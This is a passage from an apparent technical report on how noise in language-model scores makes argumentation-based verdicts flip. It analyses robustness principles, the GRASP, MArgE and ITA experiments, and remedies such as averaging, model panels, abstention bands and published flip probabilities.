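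In *A Principle-Based Robustness Analysis of Labeling-Based Bipolar Argumentation Semantics*, Al Anaissy, Chen and colleagues examine seven ways of interpreting support links under complete semantics, which includes the grounded result as its smallest and the preferred results as its largest. Under all seven interpretations, adding an attack on a rejected argument does not change the outcome, and neither does adding a support between two accepted arguments.

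However, adding support for a rejected argument can cause an accepted argument to be rejected. Under one interpretation, anything that supports an attacker also attacks the attacker's target. Suppose y attacks z but y is rejected, so z is accepted. If the system adds a support link from an accepted argument x to y, x counts as an attacker of z, and z is rejected. A language model that identifies one extra support link could therefore change the verdict on an argument at neither end of that link.

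All seven semantics pass three of the paper's tests on removing attacks, but these tests concern attacks that cannot exist in a complete outcome, such as one accepted argument attacking another. The paper also lists the outcome as unchanged when an accepted argument stops attacking a rejected one, which seems to be a mistake. If that is the only attack in the graph, removing it leaves the rejected argument with no attackers, so that argument must be accepted.

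Bistarelli, Santini and Taticchi (2018) measure robustness by counting how many times a graph can expand without changing the sets that a chosen semantics allows. This count would treat all permitted expansions alike, but score noise affects the links with the closest comparisons first, so a graph that can take dozens of additions may still depend on a single near tie.

### Stability in incomplete frameworks

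Incomplete argumentation frameworks mark some arguments or attacks as uncertain. A completion specifies which of these exist, and an argument's status is stable if it is the same in every completion. The theory mainly concerns missing information, as in Odekerken's (2025) doctoral thesis, but it also covers score noise if the system marks an attack as uncertain whenever the two scores that determine it are too close to order reliably.

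Suppose two scores are "too close" when they differ by less than 0.14, about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two scores. The order of a and b in the original four-argument graph is then uncertain, and no argument has a stable status. If a instead scores 0.90 and b scores 0.50, a and c are accepted and b is rejected in every completion. Only d is unstable, because c's attack on it may or may not succeed.

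Grounded semantics with a tolerance of 0.14 instead firmly rejects d, because it keeps c's attack unless d scores more than 0.14 above c, which it does not. The stability test is more informative here because it considers the graph both with and without the attack. It can also recognise a verdict that does not depend on the tie. Suppose a and b both attack c, and c scores only 0.50, far enough below both that neither attack is uncertain. The semantics then rejects c and accepts d, whichever of a and b scores higher.

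The uncertain links should not vary independently. If a and b attack each other and each attack may or may not exist, one completion contains neither attack and another contains both. Neither graph can arise unless the two scores are equal, because only the higher-scoring argument's attack succeeds. Including such completions can make a stable verdict look unstable. For example, grounded semantics could leave d undecided when both attacks are present. A more accurate test would consider only the graphs that some ordering of the scores can produce.

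Ten independent uncertain attacks give 1,024 completions, so checking each one separately soon becomes impractical. The persistence results can reduce the work. Adding an uncertain attack on an argument that is already rejected cannot change the grounded outcome, so the system need not recalculate it for that completion. Al Anaissy and colleagues report that an existing algorithm for incomplete frameworks uses robustness principles.

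## Experiments on whole systems

The flip probabilities so far come from formulas and assumed noise levels. Experiments on whole systems instead pass actual or simulated scores through a fixed rule and compare the results. The most direct experiment would score the same arguments many times and count how often the verdict changes. None of the experiments below does this, but each varies at least one part of a system, such as the scoring model, the semantics or the run.

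### Ranking arguments from pairwise attacks

*GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using a language model to rank the arguments in a debate. In direct ranking, the model reads the whole debate and lists the arguments from strongest to weakest. In GRASP, short for "gradual ranking with attacks and support propagation", the model judges only pairs of arguments, and a formula computes the ranking from those judgments.

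The model scores every ordered pair of arguments from 0 to 1 for how strongly the first attacks the second. A score of 1 means a direct contradiction, and 0 means the first argument supports the second or is unrelated to it. The scores form a table called the attack matrix. A debate with 20 arguments needs 20 × 19 = 380 scores, and one with 40 needs 1,560.

GRASP works out defences from the same matrix. If x attacks y and y attacks z, then x defends z, and the strength of the defence is the product of the two attack scores. Every argument starts with a strength of 1, and the formula then recalculates all the strengths until they settle:

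new strength = (1 + β × total defence) / (1 + α × total attack)

Each attack or defence counts in proportion to the current strength of the argument it comes from. Misra and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.6, and moved each strength only 90% of the way to its new value at each step. Without the defence term, the formula is the weighted h-categoriser with every base score set to 1 and a weight on each attack. GRASP therefore has noise only in attack scores, not in base scores.

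The paper's small example has four arguments and uses a β of 0.5. Argument a₃ attacks a₁ with a score of 1, a₄ attacks a₃ with a score of 1, and a₂ attacks a₄ with a score of 0.3.

| Argument | Calculation | Final strength |
|---|---|---|
| a₂ | no attackers | 1.00 |
| a₄ | 1/(1 + 0.3) | 0.77 |
| a₃ | (1 + 0.5 × 0.3)/(1 + 0.77) | 0.65 |
| a₁ | (1 + 0.5 × 0.77)/(1 + 0.65) | 0.84 |

a₁ ranks above its attacker because a₄ defends it. The formula is deterministic, but the ranking depends on the attack scores. If another model scored a₂'s attack at 0.6 instead of 0.3, a₃ would end at 0.80 and a₁ at 0.73, reversing their order.

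### Agreement between six judges

The main experiment used 300 debates on 50 motions, such as whether to break up technology monopolies or allow the sale of human organs. Five language models wrote the 7,000 arguments. In 50 of the debates (the "pool" setting), the models wrote 40 arguments per debate, independently of one another. In the other 250 (the "multi-turn" setting), one model argued both sides in turn and wrote 20 arguments per debate. Six different models then served as judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 Chat, Llama 4 Scout and MiMo-V2-Flash.

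The table shows the average agreement between two judges:

| Measure | Pool, direct | Pool, GRASP | Multi-turn, direct | Multi-turn, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.337 | 0.623 | 0.309 | 0.626 |
| Pairs of arguments in opposite order | 33.1% | 18.9% | 34.5% | 18.7% |
| Overlap in the top three | 0.385 | 0.509 | 0.410 | 0.487 |
| Overlap in the top five | 0.417 | 0.574 | 0.474 | 0.619 |

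If a system's verdict depended only on which of two randomly chosen arguments ranked higher, changing the judge would change about one verdict in three with direct ranking and about one in five with GRASP. This is a large improvement, although the paper's claim that agreement more than doubles in both settings is true only of the multi-turn debates. The gain is smaller at the top of the ranking, which matters most to a system that acts on the strongest arguments. Two judges using GRASP still share only about half of their top three arguments.

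One of the paper's examples comes from a debate about requiring warrants for searches instead of allowing police to stop and frisk people. The argument is that warrants move the authority to search from individual officers to a process with independent oversight. With direct ranking, Llama placed it 5th out of 20, Claude 7th, DeepSeek 17th, MiMo 19th and GPT-5.2 20th. The paper lists no direct rank for Gemini. With GRASP, MiMo placed it 2nd and the other five judges placed it 1st. A website that showed only the five strongest arguments would have included this one if it used Llama's direct ranking, but not if it used any of the other four models' direct rankings.

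Misra and colleagues also prove that the strengths settle if α and β are small enough, but the guarantee does not cover these debates. It requires α to be at most 1/(4T), where T is the largest total attack score on any argument. The attacks on the warrant argument alone total about 4.2 in GPT-5.2's scores, so α would have to be below 0.06. Misra and colleagues treat the condition as a worst case, and the strengths still settled on all of their synthetic test graphs with a much larger α.

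### Why the judges agree more

Very little of the gain comes from propagating attacks and defences. One variant of GRASP rescales the attack scores, which makes its ranking match the total attack on each argument almost exactly. That variant reaches a tau of 0.604 in the pool setting and 0.607 in the multi-turn setting, achieving more than 90% of the improvement over direct ranking. Adding up the attack scores would therefore achieve nearly the same agreement.

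Adding judgements together helps because unrelated errors partly cancel. Each total combines 19 judgements in the smaller debates and 39 in the larger ones, while direct ranking gets a single answer from each judge. A closer comparison would give both methods the same number of judgements, for example by asking which argument in each pair is stronger, as Ocampo and colleagues did.

The pairwise prompt also changes the task. In direct ranking, the judge decides what makes an argument strong, while in GRASP it decides only how much one text undermines another. Misra and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by giving the direct rankers a definition of the kind of strength that GRASP measures. Tau rose slightly to 0.393 in the pool setting but fell to 0.064 in the multi-turn setting. These results need caution because some of the rankings may have been malformed. For the same prompt in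 the pool setting, the paper reports that one judge differed from the consensus ranking on an average of about 3,597 pairs, although 40 arguments form only 780 pairs.

Better prompts might narrow the gap. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, asked four older models to rank arguments from the text of a debate, and compared the results with rankings from QuAD, the predecessor of DF-QuAD. QuAD was given the attack and support links, which the models had to infer. On short debates from an online encyclopedia, the average tau was 0.09 with a plain prompt and 0.42 when the prompt included worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. These figures measure agreement with a formal rule rather than between models, but models that agree more with the same rule would probably also agree more with each other. Misra and colleagues tried two other wordings for direct ranking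 and neither improved tau, but they did not use worked examples.

Part of the agreement may also reflect which side each argument is on. A multi-turn debate has ten arguments on each side, so 100 of its 190 pairs contain one argument from each side. If every judge scored the same side's arguments above all of the other side's, but ordered the arguments within each side at random, tau would still be about 0.53. The paper's five examples of arguments with stable high ranks all support the motion, which fits this explanation, but five chosen examples are weak evidence. Measuring agreement separately within each side would show whether the explanation is right.

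Correlations between two judges' attack matrices should also be read with caution, because any competent judge will give low attack scores to arguments on the same side. Most of these correlations lie between 0.55 and 0.95, which Misra and colleagues take as evidence that pairwise judgements are a stable foundation. But suppose same-side scores are all 0, and attacks between opposing arguments average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If two judges agreed only on which arguments were on the same side, their matrices would still have a correlation of about 0.75.

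### Agreement and correctness

Agreement among the six judges does not guarantee a good ranking. A test on 152 points and counterpoints that people had written for a debating website gives some evidence that the individual attack scores are meaningful. The judges gave a counterpoint's attack on its own point an average score of 0.756, compared with 0.382 for other arguments' attacks on the same point. However, the paired counterpoint was the strongest attacker for only 23% of the points, though some of the other arguments may also have been good objections.

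A ranking built from meaningful attack scores can still place arguments that don't address the main issue near the top. In a debate about giving young people's votes more weight, one argument is that secure blockchain platforms could keep such an election transparent and prevent tampering. With GRASP, four of the six judges ranked this argument 1st out of 40, and the other two ranked it 2nd and 3rd. With direct ranking, three judges ranked it 38th or 39th, and none ranked it higher than 17th.

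The argument explains how to run a weighted election but gives no reason to hold one, so other arguments are unlikely to contradict it. The pairwise prompt does not include the motion, and an unrelated argument receives the same score of 0 as a supportive one, so a judge cannot mark an argument down for being irrelevant. All six judges may rank it highly because it contains little to attack.

Misra and colleagues say that GRASP does not measure truth or persuasiveness. To check this for persuasiveness, they used it to predict which side human voters had found more convincing in 5,717 online debates. It was right 49.3% of the time, and the correlation between its scores and the size of the win was −0.009. Always choosing the side against the motion would probably have done better, since that side won 59% of the debates in the full set. But RoBERTa, a much older and smaller model than the six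 judges, scored the attacks in this test, so the result does not show how well graphs from the judges would have matched human opinion.

### Different graphs from similar scores

For the debate on technology monopolies, Misra and colleagues kept only the attacks that scored above 0.6, which is one way to prepare a graph for grounded or preferred semantics. The six judges' graphs looked clearly different in how many attacks they contained and which arguments those attacks connected.

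Even before the cut, some judges gave a score above zero to 95–98% of the possible attacks, and others to only 50–65%. Judges can differ this much even when their scores are highly correlated. If one judge gave every attack exactly half the score that another did, their scores would be perfectly correlated, but an attack that scored 0.8 with one and 0.4 with the other would remain in only one of the two graphs after the cut.

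The GRASP ranking is much less sensitive to this kind of difference, because halving every attack score leaves the order of the totals unchanged. The paper does not apply grounded or preferred semantics to the six graphs, so it is unclear how many arguments would change status. Agreement on rankings does not guarantee that these semantics would give the same verdicts.

### Three semantics in a robot-feeding decision

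Civit and colleagues kept the scores the same and changed the semantics. In their simulation, a robot feeds a patient who cannot eat independently and must choose a slow or fast pace. Both options start at 0.5, and the robot chooses the one with the higher final strength. The final strengths in the paper fit the following links:

| Argument | Links |
|---|---|
| a: Eating slowly is boring | attacks "slow" |
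| b: Eating slowly does not stress the patient | supports "slow" |
| c: The patient is vulnerable and must avoid stress | supports b |
| d: Eating slowly leaves less time with a visiting niece | supports "fast", attacks b |
| e: The patient wants to tell the niece something important | supports d |
| f: Eating quickly carries a small risk of swallowing problems | attacks "fast" |

The scores come from a user's order of preference, not from a language model. The designer chooses the highest and lowest scores, and how much larger the gap should be for a strong preference than for a slight one. For example, a user might strongly prefer arguments c and f to b and e, and slightly prefer b and e to a and d. If the scores run from 0.8 to 0.2 and a strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one, then c and f score 0.80, b and e score 0.35, and a and d score 0.20.

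Civit and colleagues generated 30,000 random combinations of preferences and design choices and recorded the robot's decision under each semantics. In the "centred" results, the highest and lowest scores are equally far from 0.5.

| Semantics compared | Same decision, centred | Kappa, centred | Same decision, not centred | Kappa, not centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic energy and Euler-based | 98% | 0.96 | 96% | 0.92 |
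| Quadratic energy and DF-QuAD | 85% | 0.65 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Euler-based and DF-QuAD | 84% | 0.62 | 81% | 0.52 |

Each comparison uses identical scores, so all of the disagreement comes from the choice of semantics. DF-QuAD differs most from the others when scores are close to 0 or 1, because it uses multiplication and they use addition. The percentages apply to one small graph, and random sampling gives strange preferences the same weight as common ones, so the figures for real patients could be quite different.

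The paper recommends DF-QuAD when a highly preferred argument should decide the outcome, as in some safety decisions, and the Euler-based semantics when users consider some arguments non-negotiable. The simulation does not test the paper's warning about DF-QuAD and noisy preferences, because it never adds noise to a user's preferences to see whether the robot's decision changes.

Agreement between semantics is also different from stability under resampling, as the robot's graph can illustrate. If all six arguments score 0.5, all three semantics choose "fast". Now suppose each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05:

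| Semantics | Strength of "slow" | Strength of "fast" | Flip probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic energy | 0.500 | 0.505 | about 14% |
| Euler-based | 0.498 | 0.515 | about 16% |
| DF-QuAD | 0.438 | 0.625 | under 0.1% |

The three rules agree on the decision, but DF-QuAD is by far the most stable. Under DF-QuAD, e's support raises d from 0.50 to 0.75, which gives "fast" a clear lead. Under the other two rules, it raises d only to about 0.6. In the transplant case, DF-QuAD was slightly less stable than the others, so neither example justifies a general preference for one rule when scores are noisy.

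Civit and colleagues also say that a narrow range of base scores makes outcomes less decisive but more stable. The effect on the stability of decisions depends on the source of the noise. In one of their examples, narrowing the range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.25–0.75 cuts the difference between the two options under quadratic energy from 0.25 to 0.12. If a user hesitates over the order of two arguments, the effect of swapping them shrinks too. But if a language model supplies scores within the narrow range and its noise stays the same size, the decision is more likely to flip because the difference is smaller.

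### Merged arguments and a single scorer

MArgE, which merges arguments from several models into one tree, is closer to the systems this report covers. Ng and colleagues tested it on 500 claims of each of the three kinds used for ArgLLM. Three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini) each wrote up to three arguments for or against a claim. GPT-4o mini scored the arguments, and in some versions the claim as well. DF-QuAD then computed the claim's final strength.

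The next table shows the accuracy of the shallow version, which has no arguments about other arguments:

| Method | Misconceptions | Multi-step reasoning | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three small models, without a graph | 0.724 | 0.642 | 0.570 |
| MArgE, neutral claim | 0.715 | 0.695 | 0.580 |
| MArgE, claim scored by GPT-4o mini | 0.837 | 0.797 | 0.715 |
| GPT-4o mini answering alone | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.760 |

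Accuracy rose by an average of 13.3 percentage points across all versions when GPT-4o mini scored the claim. Most of MArgE's advantage over a simple vote therefore depends on one model's score. On the medical claims, the full system was less accurate than GPT-4o mini answering alone. A different scorer could change many verdicts, but Ng and colleagues always used GPT-4o mini, so their experiment cannot show how many.

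The system converts the scorer's labels into base scores. A claim that GPT-4o mini labels "true" starts at 0.95, "probably true" at 0.75, and "uncertain" at 0.50. If the model switches between two neighbouring labels from one run to the next, the claim's base score can change by 0.20 or more. Arguments have seven labels spaced 0.15 apart. These fixed steps remove small fluctuations but turn a close call between two labels into a sizeable jump.

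The choice of semantics mattered mainly when GPT-4o mini scored the claim. With those scores, replacing DF-QuAD with quadratic energy lowered the shallow version's accuracy on the misconceptions from 0.820 to 0.764, so at least 28 of the 500 verdicts changed. When the claim had a neutral score, accuracy under the two semantics never differed by more than 1.4 percentage points. Changing the links had a smaller effect. When Ng and colleagues had Llama look for additional attacks and supports in the merged trees, accuracy changed by at most 2.8 points.

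The paper also tested a system without a formal rule, in which GPT-4o mini judged a debate between two of the small models, one defending the truth and the other opposing it. When Phi defended the truth against Llama on the misconceptions, accuracy was 0.684 if Llama spoke first and 0.594 if Phi did. MArgE avoids this source of variation because it has no speaking order and GPT-4o mini scores each argument separately.

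### Estimating a flip rate from accuracy

Ng and colleagues ran each version of MArgE three times at a temperature of 0.7. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs never exceeded 0.019, and they conclude that the system suits uses where reproducibility is essential. But individual verdicts can change between runs even when accuracy stays steady.

The published figures nevertheless allow a rough estimate of how often verdicts change. Suppose claim i gets the correct verdict with probability pᵢ in any run, and the results for different claims are independent. Each claim then adds pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to the variance of the number of correct verdicts. Two runs disagree on that claim with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is exactly twice as much. For N claims and an accuracy with standard deviation s, this gives

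expected share of verdicts that differ between two runs = 2 × N × s²

With 500 claims, a standard deviation of 0.01 corresponds to 2 × 500 × 0.0001 = 10% of verdicts differing between two runs of the same system on the same claims. Averaging the variances over all 24 combinations of version and claim type gives about 14%. If the paper divided by three instead of two when it calculated each variance, the estimate rises to about 21%.

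This estimate is uncertain because three runs give only a rough standard deviation, and the 24 combinations may share some of their data. It is reasonable to assume that the claims are independent, since the system handles each one separately. The estimate includes variation in the arguments as well as score noise, because the models wrote new arguments for every run. A test that kept the arguments fixed and repeated only the scoring would probably find fewer changes.

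None of these experiments reports flip rates for ethical verdicts. MArgE's claims are factual, and although the robot must weigh a patient's comfort against safety, no language model scores its arguments. The GRASP debates are the closest, since they include motions on organ sales and editing the genes of embryos, and one in six of their arguments is a moral one. When Misra and colleagues compared only the moral arguments within each debate, two judges ordered 31.0% of pairs differently with direct ranking and 17.5% with GRASP. The experiment ranks arguments but does not decide whether a motion should pass.

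The same data could be used to answer that question for model noise. Each of the 300 debates already has six attack matrices, one from each judge. A fixed rule for deciding which side wins would turn each matrix into a verdict, and the verdicts could be compared across judges. Measuring run noise as well would require at least one judge to score the same debates again.

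## Ways to reduce or report instability

A designer whose system gives different verdicts on different runs can reduce the noise in the scores, let the system answer "uncertain" in close cases, or keep the verdict and publish how easily it would change. None of the studies below counts how often verdicts flip before and after such a remedy, so the flip probabilities in this section are again calculated from stated assumptions.

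### Averaging scores and voting on verdicts

A system can reduce instability by scoring every argument several times, averaging each argument's scores and applying the semantics once to the means. If the samples are independent, averaging k of them divides the variance of each argument's score by k. For a neutral claim with one supporter and one attacker, a margin of 0.1 and a score variance of 0.013, the flip probability is 27% with one sample per argument, 11% with four and 3% with nine.

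A system can instead compute nine verdicts and take the majority. Under the same assumptions, this leaves a flip probability of about 6%, which averaging reaches with six samples. Voting needs more samples because it ignores the size of each win, so a run in which the supporter leads by 0.30 counts no more than one in which the attacker leads by 0.01.

Close cases need many more samples, since halving the margin quadruples the number required. If each score in the transplant case has a standard deviation of 0.04, reducing the flip probability to 5% takes about 7 samples per argument under quadratic energy and the Euler-based semantics, and about 12 under DF-QuAD. With four arguments, 12 samples each means 48 calls to the scoring model for a single verdict.

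The samples must also vary in the right way. The variance of 0.013 comes from Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, who measured how much the scores of a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, changed when another model reworded the arguments. It therefore reflects mainly wording noise, and sending the same text nine times would do little to reduce it. Each sample needs a fresh rewording, which costs an extra call and risks changing the argument's meaning. (The true variance may also be higher. Each argument had only three rewordings, and if the calculation divided by three instead of two, the underlying variance is nearer 0.02 and the 27% becomes about 31%.)

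Run noise can be removed with a single call if the system has access to the model's probabilities. Before a language model chooses its next word, it assigns a probability to every candidate. If it gives "80" a probability of 60% and "90" a probability of 40%, the average score is 84. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that this average consistently outperformed the single most likely score. The advantage shrinks when the model reasons in writing first, because the reasoning usually concentrates the probability on one score. That score depends on one random chain of reasoning, so it still varies between runs.

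Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested averaging repeated scores on 1,753 questions, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. A model scored each answer from 1 to 10, and the highest score won. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 71.7% with one score per answer to 81.5% with the average of eight, at five times the cost. Averaging three scores gave most of the gain.

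But ties, which counted as errors, fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. If these were ties for first place, outright wrong choices actually rose from about 8% of questions to 14%. Much of the gain therefore came from breaking ties between whole-number scores, and simply choosing randomly between the tied answers would have achieved some of it. The result is most relevant to systems with coarse scores, such as MArgE, which has seven labels.

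### Errors that the samples share

Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between samples. Suppose the supporter should lead by 0.10, but the prompt's wording favours objections and adds 0.15 to the attacker's score on every sample, so the attacker leads by 0.05 on average. With the same variance as before, a single sample gives the wrong verdict 62% of the time and nine averaged samples give it 82% of the time, so averaging makes the verdict more repeatable but less often right.

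Averaging repeated runs often doesn't remove differences between models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, compares judge models that scored the same outputs from 0 to 1. Over ten runs of one judge, the standard deviation of an output's score averaged 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the quality being scored. Across three judges, the standard deviation was 0.100 to 0.221. Averaging ten runs would reduce the first range to about 0.014–0.017 but leave most of the variation between judges.

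In *CyclicJudge* (2026), constant differences in strictness between judges account for more than 94% of the variance in benchmark results at the default setting. The share is this high partly because averaging over many questions reduces other variation. A verdict on one patient isn't averaged this way, so the other variation remains. Strictness can also matter less in an argument graph, because a strict judge lowers the scores on both sides.

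Averaging over several models addresses model noise directly, but it works well only if their errors differ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula gives the number of independent models that would carry the same information as k correlated ones:

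k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With an error correlation of 0.391, these nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. If errors in argument scores were equally correlated, averaging nine models would lower the chance of favouring the wrong side from 27% to about 18%, compared with 3% if the errors were independent.

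The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items in Kohli's main dataset, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel did worse than the best model, at 77.7% against 84.2%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right on only 90.9% of items.

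Other tests differ on how much combining models helps. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them worth about 3.5 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models, so choosing only the most accurate ones does not solve the problem. It also reports higher correlations among models from the same developer.

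Weighting the judges can help. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) combined the judges' full score distributions using weights that vary by item, and beat the strongest single judge in 12 of 16 test settings. The best method depended on the task and the set of judges, so a designer would need examples with trusted answers to choose a method.

These results concern correctness more than stability. An error that nearly all models share doesn't flip the verdict when one panel replaces another, because the new panel makes the same error. A large panel may therefore produce very stable verdicts without giving much assurance that they are correct.

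### Training a scorer through the semantics

Freedman and colleagues train a less noisy scorer instead of repeatedly sampling a noisy one. Their system, inference-time argumentation (ITA), works like the shallow version of ArgLLM with a neutral claim, except that each side can have any number of arguments. It answers "true" if the claim's strength is at least 2/3, "false" if it is at most 1/3, and "uncertain" in between.

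The scorer is Qwen3-8B with a small extra network that outputs a number from 0 to 1. It does not choose words at random, so it gives the same text the same score on every run, apart from rounding differences. The arguments, however, can still change between runs.

The extra network is first trained to imitate the scores of a prompted model. After that, the main training signal is the correct answer for each claim, which is 1 for true, 0.5 for uncertain and 0 for false. The scorer rates the arguments, DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength, and the loss is the squared distance between that strength and the correct answer. If a true claim has a supporter at 0.80 and an attacker at 0.70, its strength is 0.55 and the loss is 0.45², or about 0.20. The software then works backwards through the DF-QuAD formula to find how each score affects the loss. Here, raising the supporter's score would reduce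 the loss as much as lowering the attacker's by the same amount, so the software adjusts the model to do both.

When a side has several arguments, the size of each adjustment depends on the same slopes that determine how noise in the scores affects the claim. With the transplant scores, the training signal for P1 would be four times as strong as for P2. Training therefore concentrates on the scores that most influence the verdict.

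A second loss penalises the scorer when rewording an argument changes its score. The scorer rates three rewordings of the same argument, and the loss is the variance of the three scores. For example, scores of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90 give a loss of about 0.0067. A third loss penalises the scorer for failing to rank arguments in a given order of quality.

The next table compares scorers on the same arguments. The balanced set has 750 claims, split almost evenly between true, false and uncertain. AVeriTeC has 1,746 real-world claims, and its figures are accuracy averaged over the three answers. Random guessing would score about 0.33 on both. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and "order" is the correlation with the expected ranking of arguments by quality.

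| Scorer | Variance across rewordings | Order | Balanced set | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every argument scores 0.5 | 0 | – | 0.555 (0.519–0.591) | 0.405 (0.382–0.427) |
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | 0.013 | 0.878 | 0.585 (0.549–0.620) | 0.406 (0.381–0.430) |
| Trained on Qwen's arguments, verdict loss only | 0.007 | 0.525 | 0.588 (0.552–0.623) | 0.415 (0.388–0.442) |
| Trained on Qwen's arguments, all three losses | 0.005 | 0.944 | 0.590 (0.553–0.626) | 0.471 (0.442–0.501) |
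| Trained on GPT-5's arguments, verdict loss only | 0.008 | 0.709 | 0.677 (0.643–0.712) | 0.460 (0.431–0.488) |
| Trained on GPT-5's arguments, all three losses | 0.006 | 0.921 | 0.584 (0.548–0.619) | 0.466 (0.438–0.495) |

Training lowers the variance across rewordings from 0.013 to between 0.005 and 0.008. For a margin of 0.1, the flip probability would fall from 27% to between 16% and 21%. This is about the same benefit as averaging two or three samples, assuming that training leaves the margin unchanged. If training moved all the scores closer together, it would reduce both the variance and the margin, and the verdicts might flip just as often.

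The most consistent scorers were not always the most accurate. The highest accuracy on the balanced set, 0.677, came from the trained scorer with the highest variance. Adding the consistency and ranking losses to its training lowered its accuracy to 0.584, no better than prompting. On AVeriTeC, the same losses raised the accuracy of the scorer trained on Qwen's arguments from 0.415 to 0.471. Versions of Qwen3-8B that answered directly, without arguments, did about as well as the best trained scorers, reaching up to 0.659 on the balanced set and 0.485 on AVeriTeC.

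Training on the verdict alone also made the scorers worse at ranking arguments. Freedman and colleagues suggest that noise in their synthetic data may be partly responsible. Another possible reason is that the verdict loss rewards a scorer for recognising true claims and giving high scores to the arguments that support them, regardless of those arguments' quality. The scores would then measure argument strength less accurately, and a verdict based on them would be harder to explain.

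The choice of semantics made no consistent difference to accuracy. Freedman and colleagues retrained all four scorers with quadratic energy and tested them on both sets of claims. Quadratic energy was more accurate in four of the eight comparisons and DF-QuAD in the other four.

Training does not remove model noise. The two scorers trained with only the verdict loss had the same base model and rated the same arguments. They differed only in the set of arguments they learned from, but their accuracies were 0.588 and 0.677, so at least 67 of the 750 verdicts differed.

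ITA needs little computing, since its main phase took 10 to 20 minutes on three data-centre processors. The need for labels is a greater obstacle, because ITA learned from 1,000 claims with known answers and no comparable set exists for cases like the transplant patient's.

### Perfectly stable scores

The scorer in the first row of the table, which gives every argument 0.5, is a useful check on any claim about stability. It has no run, wording or model noise, and it needs no model calls. Its accuracy on the balanced set was only three percentage points below that of the prompted scorer, with overlapping confidence intervals. On AVeriTeC the two were practically equal.

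With constant scores, the verdict depends only on how many arguments each side has. Three supporters and one attacker give an aggregate of 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 and a strength of about 0.69, so the answer is "true". With two attackers, no number of supporters can produce "true", because the strength stays below 0.625.

Counting arguments may work fairly well here because Freedman and colleagues took the balanced set's uncertain claims from a collection of debate topics, which tend to have arguments on both sides, and its true and false claims from a different collection. Whatever the reason, low score variance proves little by itself. A designer also needs evidence that the scores change when argument quality changes, as in the ranking test.

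### Answering "uncertain" in close cases

ITA's range from 1/3 to 2/3 is an abstention band. Under DF-QuAD, a neutral claim's strength stays inside the band when the aggregate is between −1/3 and 1/3. The transplant case falls well inside the band under all three semantics, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 would almost never move it out. A hospital could refer such cases to its ethics committee.

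The next table compares two independent runs for a claim with one supporter and one attacker, again with a score variance of 0.013:

| Supporter's average lead | Opposite verdicts, no band | Opposite verdicts, with band | Any difference, with band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | under 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.10 | 39% | under 0.1% | 14% |
| 0.20 | 19% | under 0.1% | 33% |
| 0.33 | 4% | under 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.2% | under 0.1% | 26% |

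The band almost eliminates outright reversals, but it replaces one edge, at 0.5, with two, at 1/3 and 2/3. Without the band, two runs gave the same verdict 96% of the time on a case with an average lead of 0.33. That case now sits exactly on an edge, and in half of all pairs of runs, one verdict is "true" and the other is "uncertain". As with a tolerance on comparisons, whether this trade is worthwhile depends on what happens to the undecided cases.

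The drawback is that fewer runs reach a decision. With an average lead of 0.10, about 92% of runs return "uncertain". Averaging the scores before computing the verdict narrows the zone around each edge where answers vary, so with nine samples a lead of 0.50 almost always gives "true". A case exactly on an edge still has an even chance of either answer.

These cut-offs are stricter under the other two semantics than under DF-QuAD. For a neutral claim, "true" requires an aggregate of at least 0.71 under quadratic energy and 0.92 under the Euler-based semantics. Under the Euler-based semantics, "false" requires an aggregate of −1.39 or lower. With one supporter and one attacker, the aggregate cannot fall below −1, so the system could never reject the claim.

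Freedman and colleagues tested how other cut-offs affected accuracy. When they used cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6 while training the argument writer, one version of ITA improved on AVeriTeC and got worse on the balanced set, while another did the opposite. They did not measure how often verdicts changed between runs.

A verdict of "uncertain" can also have different causes. A claim gets a strength of 0.5 when two excellent arguments cancel each other out, but also when the model finds no arguments. Anyone who receives such a case needs to see the graph as well as the verdict.

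### Publishing how fragile a verdict is

A system can also leave its verdict unchanged and report a flip probability beside it. The direct way to estimate this probability is to score the arguments many times, compute a verdict from each set of scores, and find the fraction that differ from the verdict on the average scores. The estimate is rough when there are few runs. If the true flip probability is 27%, an estimate from 20 runs has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If none of the 20 runs flips, the result is still compatible with a flip probability as high as 14%.

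The report should specify what varied between the runs. A flip probability from repeated runs of one prompt does not measure how stable the verdict is under other wordings or models. It is also not the probability that the verdict is wrong. Lail and Markham used the spread of a model's repeated scores to predict its errors. In random pairs of one wrong and one right judgement, the wrong one had the larger spread only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

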